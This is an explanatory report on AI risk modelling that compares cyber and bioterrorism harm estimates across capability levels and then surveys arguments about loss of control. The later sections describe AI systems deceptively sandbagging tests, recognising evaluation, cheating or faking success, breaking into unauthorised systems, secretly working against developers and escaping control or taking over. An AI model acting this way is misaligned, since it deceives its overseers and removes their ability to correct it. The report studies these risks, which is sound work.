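The amateur phishing scenario had the largest increase at the state of the art, because AI can already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients. Among the other scenarios, the size of the increase had no clear relation to the attacker's skill. The phishing result depends on the large assumption that skill at hacking problems indicates skill at writing fraudulent emails, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people.

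No single factor explained the increases either. Murray and colleagues divided each increase among the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's multiplier. In the invented example, the highly capable system doubles the number of attackers, triples the probability of success and multiplies each of the other two factors by 1.5. The tripling then accounts for 42% of the increase, the doubling for 27%, and the other two for 16% each. In the real study, the factor that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The reasons given with the estimates were the risk of getting caught and a shortage of the equipment that attacks need.

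There was little evidence that AI lets ransomware groups take on larger and better-defended targets, and the evidence for sabotage was mixed. More ransomware groups attacked small firms, but hardly any more attacked large ones. In the sabotage case, as capability increased, the number of attackers targeting the very large electricity company grew more than the number targeting the regional one, but the number of successful attacks on it grew less.

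#### People and language models gave different answers

Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist then reviewed all the results for implausible values.

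Murray and colleagues could compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts only on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the increase in total harm estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times as large as the language model's. The difference grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, the study understates how steeply harm rises with capability.

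The human answers also had problems. One expert estimated a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so as the tasks got harder. Only some of the nine experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from everyone else's, although such a gap is a reason to be less certain.

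#### Most of the scenarios are not catastrophes

The study measures total economic damage per year, so a thousand small frauds count the same as one disaster that costs as much in total. The ransomware groups in the study seek about $100,000 from a small firm and about $1 million from a large one. Even if AI makes such crimes far more common, hardly any single attack would exceed California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

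Sabotage of the very large electricity company comes closest to catastrophic harm. About a million customers lose power, and the attackers intend to cause billions of dollars in direct losses. People could also die if hospitals lost electricity, but the study measures only financial losses. No panel of human experts has estimated this scenario, so the result most relevant to catastrophic harm is among the least well supported.

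### What the estimates say about a dominant range

The cyber study estimates how much damage attackers would do in a year if they all had a system of a given level, which is close to conditional harm. It does not estimate how many years attackers will have such a system, or how many of them will get past the developer's safeguards. Both numbers are needed to calculate which level contributes most.

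Suppose that attackers in the invented example use the moderately capable system for three years and the highly capable one for a fourth. The first adds 3 × $37.6 million, or about $113 million, in harm and the second adds $250 million, so the highly capable system accounts for 69% of the added harm. Now suppose that safeguards prevent nine in ten attackers from using the highly capable system, that those attackers keep using the weaker one, and that the added harm is proportional to the number of attackers with access. The highly capable system's share falls to 15%, even though the estimates of harm at each level are the same.

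The study gives some evidence against cyber risk peaking at a low level of capability. Harm was higher at saturation than at the state of the art, so total harm could peak early only if the stronger systems were used much less or protection against them were much better. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study leaves out defenders' responses, which could slow the rise in harm or even reverse it.

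No one knows how far the rise continues. The estimates stop at saturation because a system that can solve every task on a benchmark gets the same score as a much stronger one, and the experts answered no questions about anything harder than the hardest task. Researchers could extend the line through the existing points, but they would have no evidence that it stays straight. Given its hacking abilities, OpenAI's Astra is very likely well past the study's state of the art and may be near or beyond the last estimated point.

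The missing part of the curve could be the most important. Contributions are not guaranteed to shrink eventually, as they are in the earthquake calculation. The probability that a cyberattack succeeds cannot exceed 100%, but the number of attackers and the damage per attack have no obvious limit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers get a still stronger system for one year, and that it would add $5 billion in harm. It would contribute $500 million in expectation, more than both weaker systems together, but a benchmark that ends at the highly capable system would not measure it.

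### Bands instead of exact numbers

Some researchers think exact figures give a false sense of precision. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity. A band can cover a factor of ten or more, and severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. To estimate likelihood, an assessor multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. The SaferAI method estimates each step of an attack separately.

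Assessors using the banded method also search for risks differently. They work through a list of a system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, tools and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features of the system that could cause them. This search is more likely to find an unfamiliar danger than a selection based on past crimes. Assessors record their assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that wide bands are appropriately precise where there is little or no historical data. The tenfold disagreement between people and a language model over ordinary ransomware gives their argument some support.

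Bands are often too wide to show which capability level dominates. If one level contributes between 10 and 100 expected deaths and the next contributes between 100 and 1,000, the second level's share of their combined total could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. We could then conclude that the second level matters at least as much as the first, but not whether it accounts for 80% of the harm.

### Networks of causes

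A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that influence it. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks for its calculations, but they mostly follow a single chain of attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) proposes a broader use. Its network represents defences as well as attackers' abilities and outputs the probability that a threat crosses a preset limit, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026). Crossing the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

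Including defences addresses one of the largest omissions in SaferAI's cyber study. A network can also model how several abilities tend to improve together. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI's method captures some of these links by tying its estimates to benchmark scores, but it leaves out others. For example, it doesn't include the link between success rates and the number of attackers, although more criminals will presumably attempt attacks if they succeed more often.

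Networks quickly become hard to fill in. If ten yes-or-no variables influence another variable, someone has to supply a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. To compare expected losses across capability levels, an analyst would need both the probability that a threat crosses a limit and an estimate of how large the losses are once it has.

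### Can anyone check the estimates?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They call the results illustrative, not forecasts, and publish them so that other experts can find the particular numbers they disagree with. They do think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Which capability level contributes most is also a relative question, but answering it requires the ratio between harm at one level and harm at another. The human experts and the language model differed most on that ratio, so the study supports the direction of the change in harm between levels much better than its size.

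The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with flood models and flood records. This is hard to do for AI risk models because, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their report on a workshop of 22 experts, the catastrophes in these models have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. The models are meant to help prevent catastrophes, so testing them cannot wait until enough have happened.

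Even for ordinary cybercrime, the data are poor. Victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, attackers seldom disclose their failures, and different sources give very different figures for the same damage. Incident records often don't show whether the attacker used AI. As more criminals use AI, attacks without it will become harder to observe, making the baseline damage without AI harder to estimate. Flat reported losses would still count strongly against a model that predicted a tenfold rise in damage. But AI and crime are both changing quickly, so a change in losses is hard to tie to one level of capability.

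Using language models as experts is partly circular, since they are the same kind of system as the ones that pose the risk. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may recognise when they are helping to assess AI risk and give biased answers. Agreement with human experts offers limited reassurance, because human experts can disagree among themselves. In earlier tests, SaferAI's simulated experts closely matched only one of two groups of human experts.

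If testers fail to draw out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, its benchmark score will be too low and so will the estimated harm in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if their model included it.

The nine scenarios also cover only a small part of all possible cyberattacks, and several participants in the workshop saw estimates of this kind as lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is large enough to act on, but not that a system is safe. If the missing scenarios mostly involve very capable systems, as new kinds of attack probably do, leaving them out will make weaker systems seem to contribute a larger share of expected harm than they do.

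Analysts can partly check harm estimates by varying an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, or by building several models on different assumptions and looking for results they share. For example, two models might give different estimates of the damage but both imply that the same protection would prevent most of it. Researchers can also test single steps in a model. If a model estimates that a particular AI system doubles a novice's chance of breaking into a computer, a randomised trial can compare novices with and without the system. SaferAI hopes to record its predictions before such trials begin. Trials can test only systems that exist, though, so estimates for more capable ones will still depend on expert judgement.

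## Which potential attackers contribute most to AI-assisted biological risk?

Biologists with doctorates probably account for most of today's risk that a lone attacker will cause an epidemic. If AI could coach people through laboratory work, most of the risk would shift to people with ordinary science degrees, who outnumber those biologists by more than a hundred to one. Both conclusions follow from the numbers in Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a risk model written for the research organisation GovAI. They depend on how many people in each group would want to attempt an attack, which nobody knows.

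Righetti defines a lone attacker as anyone who acts alone or with up to four others, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He focuses on lone attackers because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. His model excludes states and larger groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, so his totals are closer to a lower bound on overall biological risk.

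### Six factors and three groups

Like the cyber estimates, the model multiplies a chain of factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection. R is the share of people with both abilities who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and for others who have enough money.

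Righetti scales up American statistics on degrees and wealth to estimate that the groups contain about 150,000 biologists, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others worldwide.

Experts disagree strongly about how many of these people could make a virus. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success and novices at most 5%. A later survey implied about 11% for the biologists and 1% for the graduates. Righetti settles on 20% for the biologists and 1% for the graduates.

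Most people who started would also give up. Based on past terrorist plots and a survey, Righetti assumes that 32% of those willing to work for one month would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The survey answers imply that people who persist for at least a year would account for 63% of successes among science graduates. To raise the graduates' overall success rate by much, AI would therefore have to help the less patient majority succeed within three to six months, which is harder than speeding up the few who are determined.

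Righetti uses the same values for the last two factors for every group. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, based on private conversations with experts whose views varied widely. He takes the average toll of 2.5 million deaths from the record of natural epidemics.

### What AI would do to the total

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months is 10 percentage points higher among those with access to the system. In the second, graduates write attack plans with the system's help, and a panel of judges rates the plans satisfactory.

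If such a system became available without safeguards, the number of people able to carry out an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance of an epidemic grows less than the number of capable people because most of the people who gained this ability would be less inclined to try. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15% to 13%.

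The death figures are medians of his simulated results, so they are lower than averages would be. For example, multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 a year, nearly twice his figure of 2,000.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predictions) reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six specialists expected 350,000 capable people with AI, about a third of Righetti's number. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft, including his estimates, before they answered, so their agreement with him is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

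A more capable system might also help people identify viruses that are more likely to spread and kill. In that scenario, Righetti raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise to about 52,000 a year. The specialists' median was 68,000.

Like the cyber study, Righetti's model estimates conditional harm but not exposure. Compared with no AI, the laboratory coach adds about 12,000 expected deaths per year of unguarded access, and the system that also finds viruses adds about 50,000. Three months of unguarded access to the stronger system would add about as many expected deaths as a year of access to the weaker one.

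### Dividing the risk by group

The table below treats Righetti's values of O as success rates. He derives them that way in his chapter on the factor, where he gives trained biologists the higher rate because he expects them to overcome these obstacles more easily. His summary table instead labels the values as the share of people who would still fail at this stage. Reading them as failure rates would cut the biologists' share of today's risk to 36%.

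| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% with AI | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 2 → 44 | 0.7 → 13 |
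| Share of the risk | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Righetti does not publish the shares, so the last two rows come from multiplying his central values. This gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it, while the medians of his simulations are 0.15% and 1.05%. His medians for the yearly chance of an attack without AI are 0.35% from the biologists, 0.1% from the graduates and 0.05% from others, which is nearly the same split as in the table. His summary gives 33% for the graduates and others, while his detailed tables give 26%, but using 26% changes no share by more than five percentage points.

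Without AI, biologists contribute the most risk even though they are the smallest group, because they are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. With AI, the graduates' contribution grows 22-fold, because their success rate rises 11-fold and Righetti assumes that twice as many of those capable would try once they knew their chances had improved. The biologists' contribution only doubles. Of the risk that AI adds, 69% comes from science graduates, 21% from others and 10% from biologists.

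AI that can teach a large group of people who have some training could thus add more risk than AI that helps the few experts, partly because experts have less room to improve. A biologist's chance of success in the laboratory can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%, whereas a graduate's could in principle rise a hundredfold.

Laboratory skill is also a bottleneck, and harm can jump at the capability level where AI overcomes it. A system that could spot and correct novices' mistakes in the lab might make millions of people a concern, even if it scored no better on a written test than one that could only explain textbook biology.

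#### Experts could still dominate at higher capability levels

The model probably understates what experts could do with very capable AI, because it assumes everyone's attacks are equally deadly. Righetti's reviewers thought the chance of a release becoming an epidemic would depend on who was behind it. If that chance were twice as high for biologists as for everyone else, biologists' share of the risk with AI would rise from 18% to 30%.

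Suppose instead that AI can help find more dangerous viruses, but only trained biologists can use the discovery. If the higher values from Righetti's virus-discovery scenario apply only to these biologists, they would account for 56% of expected deaths. The group that contributes most to the risk could therefore change twice as AI improves, from experts to graduates when AI becomes a good teacher, and back to experts when AI can extend what the best-trained people know how to do.

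### How far the answer depends on intent

Intent is the factor with the weakest evidence. Righetti found 13 recorded attempts to obtain biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half by people with a science degree. From these and other case studies, he estimates about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents are almost ten times as common, at about 0.08 per million person-years (32 in 400 million). Specialists and forecasters in a survey gave far higher rates, from 1 to 100 per million for biologists, but Righetti suspects some of them misread the question.

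He assumes that biologists are the most likely to try because they know that such an attack is possible, and people are more willing to attempt what they expect to achieve. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. But the tenfold gap between biologists and graduates is a judgement, and the shares are sensitive to it.

| Assumption about intent | Biologists' share without AI | Biologists' share with AI | Graduates' share with AI |
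|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's values | 70% | 18% | 63% |
| AI does not make anyone more willing to try | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Capable people in all groups are equally willing | 13% | 3% | 51% |
| Biologists are ten times as willing as he assumes | 96% | 68% | 25% |

If everyone were equally willing to attempt an attack, biologists would not dominate the risk even today. The shift towards graduates is less sensitive to assumptions about willingness. For biologists to contribute as much risk as graduates once AI can coach both, about 1.1 in every million capable biologists would have to attempt an attack each year, 18 times the rate Righetti assumes for graduates with AI. However, his interval for biologists extends to 3 per million, so 1.1 is within the range he considers plausible.

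Expected deaths are also sensitive to intent. In Righetti's simulations, they stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to 1 per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Many attempts probably never become public. Official records show about 0.3 cases a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti the true rate was above 10. If records miss the same proportion of attempts in every group, the total risk is higher than he estimates but each group's share is unchanged. The shares would be wrong if trained people were better at hiding their attempts, which is quite possible. Police and intelligence agencies have better data on this than academics do.

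### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure laboratory success much more directly than intent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. In the summer of 2025, the trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked for eight weeks without human help on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using materials that pose little danger.

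The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' biological safety filters were switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment.

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, finishing all three core tasks. Four people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

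Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

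To meet Righetti's threshold of a 10-percentage-point increase over the internet group's 6.6%, people with AI would have to be 2.5 times as likely to finish. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell well short of the threshold, although the trial does not quite rule out that they reached it. The threshold would also be easier to pass in this trial than in Righetti's, because the participants worked on separate, partly simplified tasks in a laboratory that others had equipped.

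#### Why AI did not help more

Many people had expected a larger effect because AI does well on written biology tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22% on hard questions about virology experiments, while novices using AI scored 28% and recent models on their own scored 55–61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices given up to 13 hours with several AI models beat experts on several computer-based tests. However, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models' answers.

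In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models' wrong answers were part of the problem. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent errors. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This matters for predicting what later models can do, because developers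 can correct bad advice more easily than they can give a novice hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that advice from 2026 models is already more accurate.

Experts may be better at catching such mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can judge an answer and ask a more precise question, whereas novices may not notice the error. If so, imperfect AI may help experts more than novices, the opposite of the pattern in Righetti's scenario. Suppose AI doubles the biologists' chance of success, multiplies everyone else's by only 1.4, and changes nobody's intent. The biologists' share of the risk would then rise from 70% to 76%. The trial included no trained biologists, so it cannot show whether they would have gained more.

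### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of an outbreak from test results like these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

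According to Hindustan Times, the latest models already match such teams on the virology test. The laboratory trial casts doubt on whether this alone multiplies the risk by five, because models that beat individual experts on written tests did not help more novices complete the core tasks. The trial does not refute the specialists' forecast, which assumed other capabilities too.

In a second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Righetti's model relies on expert judgement about this kind of success rate, so these errors are a reason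 to treat his values for laboratory success with caution.

After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 kept their estimate and nine raised it. The small change makes sense if they thought most of the risk came from laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, both of which the question covered.

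The forecasters also expected novices' success to matter less than it does in Righetti's model. If a future trial found that 25% of people with AI finished the core tasks, against 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%, roughly double the baseline. In Righetti's model, a 10-point rise in novices' success, together with better planning, multiplies the risk by seven. Part of the difference arises because Parry and colleagues included accidents and attacks by any group, which AI for novices would hardly affect, and counted only outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. But the absolute increase is also smaller, at about 0.4 percentage points against Righetti's 0.9, which suggests that many forecasters think intent or other obstacles limit the risk more than he does.

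Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models. The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. To match the rise in Righetti's threshold, about 17% would have to finish, assuming the internet group did as well as before. The forecasts may prove too low, because the models' advice has become more accurate and the forecasters had just seen a disappointing result.

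## At what capability level is the risk of losing control greatest?

Researchers disagree about whether people are most likely to lose control of AI when it first matches human experts, when it moderately surpasses them, or when it is far beyond them. They have even less evidence than Righetti had for biological attacks. No AI system has escaped control and caused a catastrophe, and there are no counts of attackers or past plots to start from, so researchers mostly offer arguments, with a few guessed numbers.

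How much a capability level contributes depends on four factors: whether an AI system has the means to overpower or outwit people, whether it has a motive to do so, whether the safeguards against it fail, and exposure. The first three make up conditional harm. In a model of bioterrorism, a person has the motive and AI mostly supplies the means. In loss of control, greater capability can change all four factors, and it may raise some while lowering others.

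### The safety tax

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much work it takes to keep a dangerous technology safe as it becomes more powerful. The safety tax at a given capability level is the amount people need to have spent on safety by then, divided by the amount they have spent on capability. If developers have spent $100 billion making AI more capable and need to have spent $20 billion making it safe, the tax is 20%. The tax can exceed 100%, since safety may require more spending than capability.

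The shape of the curve of tax against capability depends on the problem. Some problems have solutions that people can reuse with little effort. Builders with fire-resistant materials, for example, can put up much larger buildings without solving the problem of fire again. Computer security keeps needing new solutions because new infrastructure opens new ways to attack it. Most technologies have problems of both kinds, so Cotton-Barratt expects a typical curve to start low, rise to a peak and then level off. A weak technology needs little protection, while a stronger one needs both protective measures and research to develop them. Once the research is finished, the tax consists only of the measures. He allows that a curve could have several peaks, or no peak at all if the safety research finishes early.

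A high peak in the safety tax is hard to get through because companies and governments must all agree to spend so much on safety. A sudden peak is hard too. Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and $10 billion on safety, and the latest advance raises the required tax from 10% to 30% of capability spending. They would need to spend another $20 billion on safety before spending anything more on capability.

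No level of spending removes all the risk, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, each showing the tax that keeps risk within a fixed limit. The table gives two contours with invented numbers, and the last column shows the risk with a 50% tax throughout.

| Capability level | Tax that limits risk to 10% | Tax that limits risk to 1% | Risk if developers pay 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
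| Roughly human | 1% | 5% | Below 1% |
| Mild superintelligence | 30% | 200% | Between 1% and 10% |
| Moderate superintelligence | 80% | 500% | Above 10% |
| Strong superintelligence | 10% | 25% | Below 1% |

Contours lie far apart when people do not know how hard the safety problem is, which Cotton-Barratt thinks may be the case for AI.

Risk peaks where the required tax peaks only if developers do not pay enough to match it. If the developers in the table paid 500% at the moderate level, the risk there would fall to 1%. Competition makes that unlikely. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models rivals who divide their money between safety and performance. Spending on safety lowers the chance of disaster but leaves less for keeping up with the others.

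### The case for a peak at moderate superintelligence

For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. He doesn't define these levels precisely, but they lie above human ability and well short of the strongest systems anyone could build.

He argues that an early AI system, about as clever as a person, would struggle to gain enough power of its own to threaten humanity. Criminal gangs might offer it a base, but it would have to compete with criminals who use AI for their own purposes. To become a leading AI developer itself, it would need vast computing power and a large organisation that nobody noticed. It could instead stay inside an existing company and quietly steer the work there. But the staff would watch for this and would control the machines, so the system would need to know far more than they did about what was going on.

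These obstacles make human extinction or a permanent loss of power unlikely, but they don't make smaller catastrophes unlikely. The risk could therefore peak earlier than Cotton-Barratt expects if the threshold for catastrophe is as low as California's.

At the highest capability levels, he expects safeguards to have caught up. The first methods for building very capable AI may require a lot of supervision, but later research should find designs that think safely without it. Moderately superintelligent systems could do much of that research. By then, developers would also have had a lot of practice making dangerous systems safe, and everyone would understand the danger better, so it would be easier to agree on costly precautions.

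At middle levels of capability, AI might do some kinds of research far better than people and other kinds hardly at all. Cotton-Barratt thinks no field can get far ahead of the others below those levels, because automation itself still advances at a human pace. Strong superintelligence could automate every field well, so progress in each field would depend largely on how much computing power people gave that field. If AI becomes good at capability research long before it becomes good at safety research, the required safety tax will rise sharply. The opposite could happen too, but capability research has clearer measures of success, which makes it easier to automate. Safety research may also require good judgement about questions that nobody can test directly.

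So risk peaks because safeguards lag behind means. The argument is weakest on why risk would fall after the peak. Cotton-Barratt's general reason for expecting the tax to level off is that people eventually finish the research, but strong superintelligence could arrive long before that. He also concedes that a new kind of AI could make old safety methods obsolete, though he thinks some of the general lessons would still apply. If AI had taken over most safety research and each new generation of systems still needed a higher tax than the last, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

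Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this view and has invited others to argue that the risk peaks at a different capability level. He also leaves open how long people would use moderately superintelligent systems, so his argument supports a peak in conditional harm (the harm expected if systems at that level are used) more directly than a peak in contribution (that level's share of total expected harm).

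### Why risk may climb steeply when AI can do AI research

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects risk to rise quickly around the point where AI can replace much of human mental work. Redwood's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025) gives three separate reasons for this.

People will give more capable systems more freedom to act. When Greenblatt wrote, AI mostly did limited jobs, and people checked the results where mistakes would be serious. He expects companies to run later systems at massive scale with little supervision, because that will be very productive. This raises exposure. It also raises conditional harm, because a system with wide access can do more damage per hour of use.

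More capable systems will also be better at gaining power against people's wishes. Greenblatt distinguishes between sabotaging assigned work, escaping the developer's control and taking over the world. Even if a careless company made escape easy, a system would still need great ability to outcompete humanity and take over.

The third reason is that AI may become more likely to develop aims that go unnoticed and lead it to deceive its developers. Greenblatt thinks the chance of this is higher if AI can do a lot of reasoning that people can't read, and he expects that ability to grow. He also expects developers to rely more on training with long tasks, which he thinks adds to the danger.

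Risk can climb steeply because these changes multiply, like the factors in the cyber estimates. Greenblatt estimates that AI that triples the pace of AI research poses a risk equivalent to a 0.25% chance of takeover. His estimate rises to 5% for AI that speeds up the research tenfold, and to 25% for AI only just able to do all of the research itself. These figures assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden harmful aims.

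If we treat the three levels as successive stages, the last accounts for about 83% of their combined risk. Risk could peak at a still higher level, since Greenblatt gives no figure for anything stronger. Greenblatt's guesses already account for wider use, so multiplying them by exposure would count some of that use twice.

The three reasons are also connected. A reader commenting on *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that training works better on less capable systems because people can still judge their work well. When people can't, their misjudgments teach the system the wrong aims. On this view, greater capability makes harmful aims more likely as well as more dangerous.

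#### Which level gets the blame?

Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast) that he expects AI to do all of AI research by about 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. Within about a year of that point, he thinks, AI would probably beat people at every job. He also thinks it fairly likely that these systems would secretly work against their developers.

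Like Cotton-Barratt, he worries that some kinds of research will get ahead of others. AI would do best at AI research whose results are easy to check, while making its successors safe depends on subtler work. Even without malice, the first systems to run the research might carelessly build successors with worse aims than their own.

Harm is hard to assign to one capability level when one AI system builds another. If a careless research system builds a far more capable one that takes over, a calculation of expected harm counts the harm at the second system's level, because that system causes it directly. But the best chance of preventing it may have come a generation or two earlier. The level that contributes most to expected harm would then differ from the level where prevention helps most.

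The handover could also go well if the systems that take over the research are careful and well-intentioned, since each generation could then make the next one safer. Greenblatt thinks this is possible, but warns that even well-intentioned systems might report that they could not make their successors safe in the time available.

#### Is motive growing?

The least certain of Greenblatt's three reasons is that harmful aims become more likely as capability grows. Patel objected that developers also put enormous effort into training AI to behave well. He said misbehaviour in one company's tests had declined unevenly across model generations, even as the company used more of the type of training that worries Greenblatt.

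Greenblatt agreed that better scores are some evidence of better behaviour, but models often seem to know when someone is testing them. He had expected misbehaviour to become rarer and its worst cases more serious, and he thinks this has roughly happened, apart from a recent increase in frequency that surprised him. He sees the worst behaviour on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where the model may cheat or pretend to have succeeded. His argument about motive would look much weaker if new models reliably admitted their failures on such tasks and their worst misbehaviour became milder as well as rarer.

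Cheating is also very different from taking over the world. Patel could imagine a dishonest AI manager inflating a company's profits until the company collapsed, but he compared the result to a series of sudden market crashes. Greenblatt thinks a habit of cheating on particular tasks could grow into a general drive to score well by any means, which could lead to takeover once AI could run the whole economy. That would require the drive to spread far beyond the situations that produced it.

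AI behaviour in 2026 fits one of Greenblatt's predictions from 2025, that harmful aims would become plausible well before AI had the ability and access to make takeover likely. The interview covers several cases of models breaking into systems they were not supposed to touch, and none came close to a global catastrophe. These cases support the prediction only weakly, because cheating on a task is not the same as plotting against people.

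### The view that far-superhuman systems dominate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the main danger comes from artificial superintelligence. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines this as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity, including science, economics and war. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act soon and forcefully.

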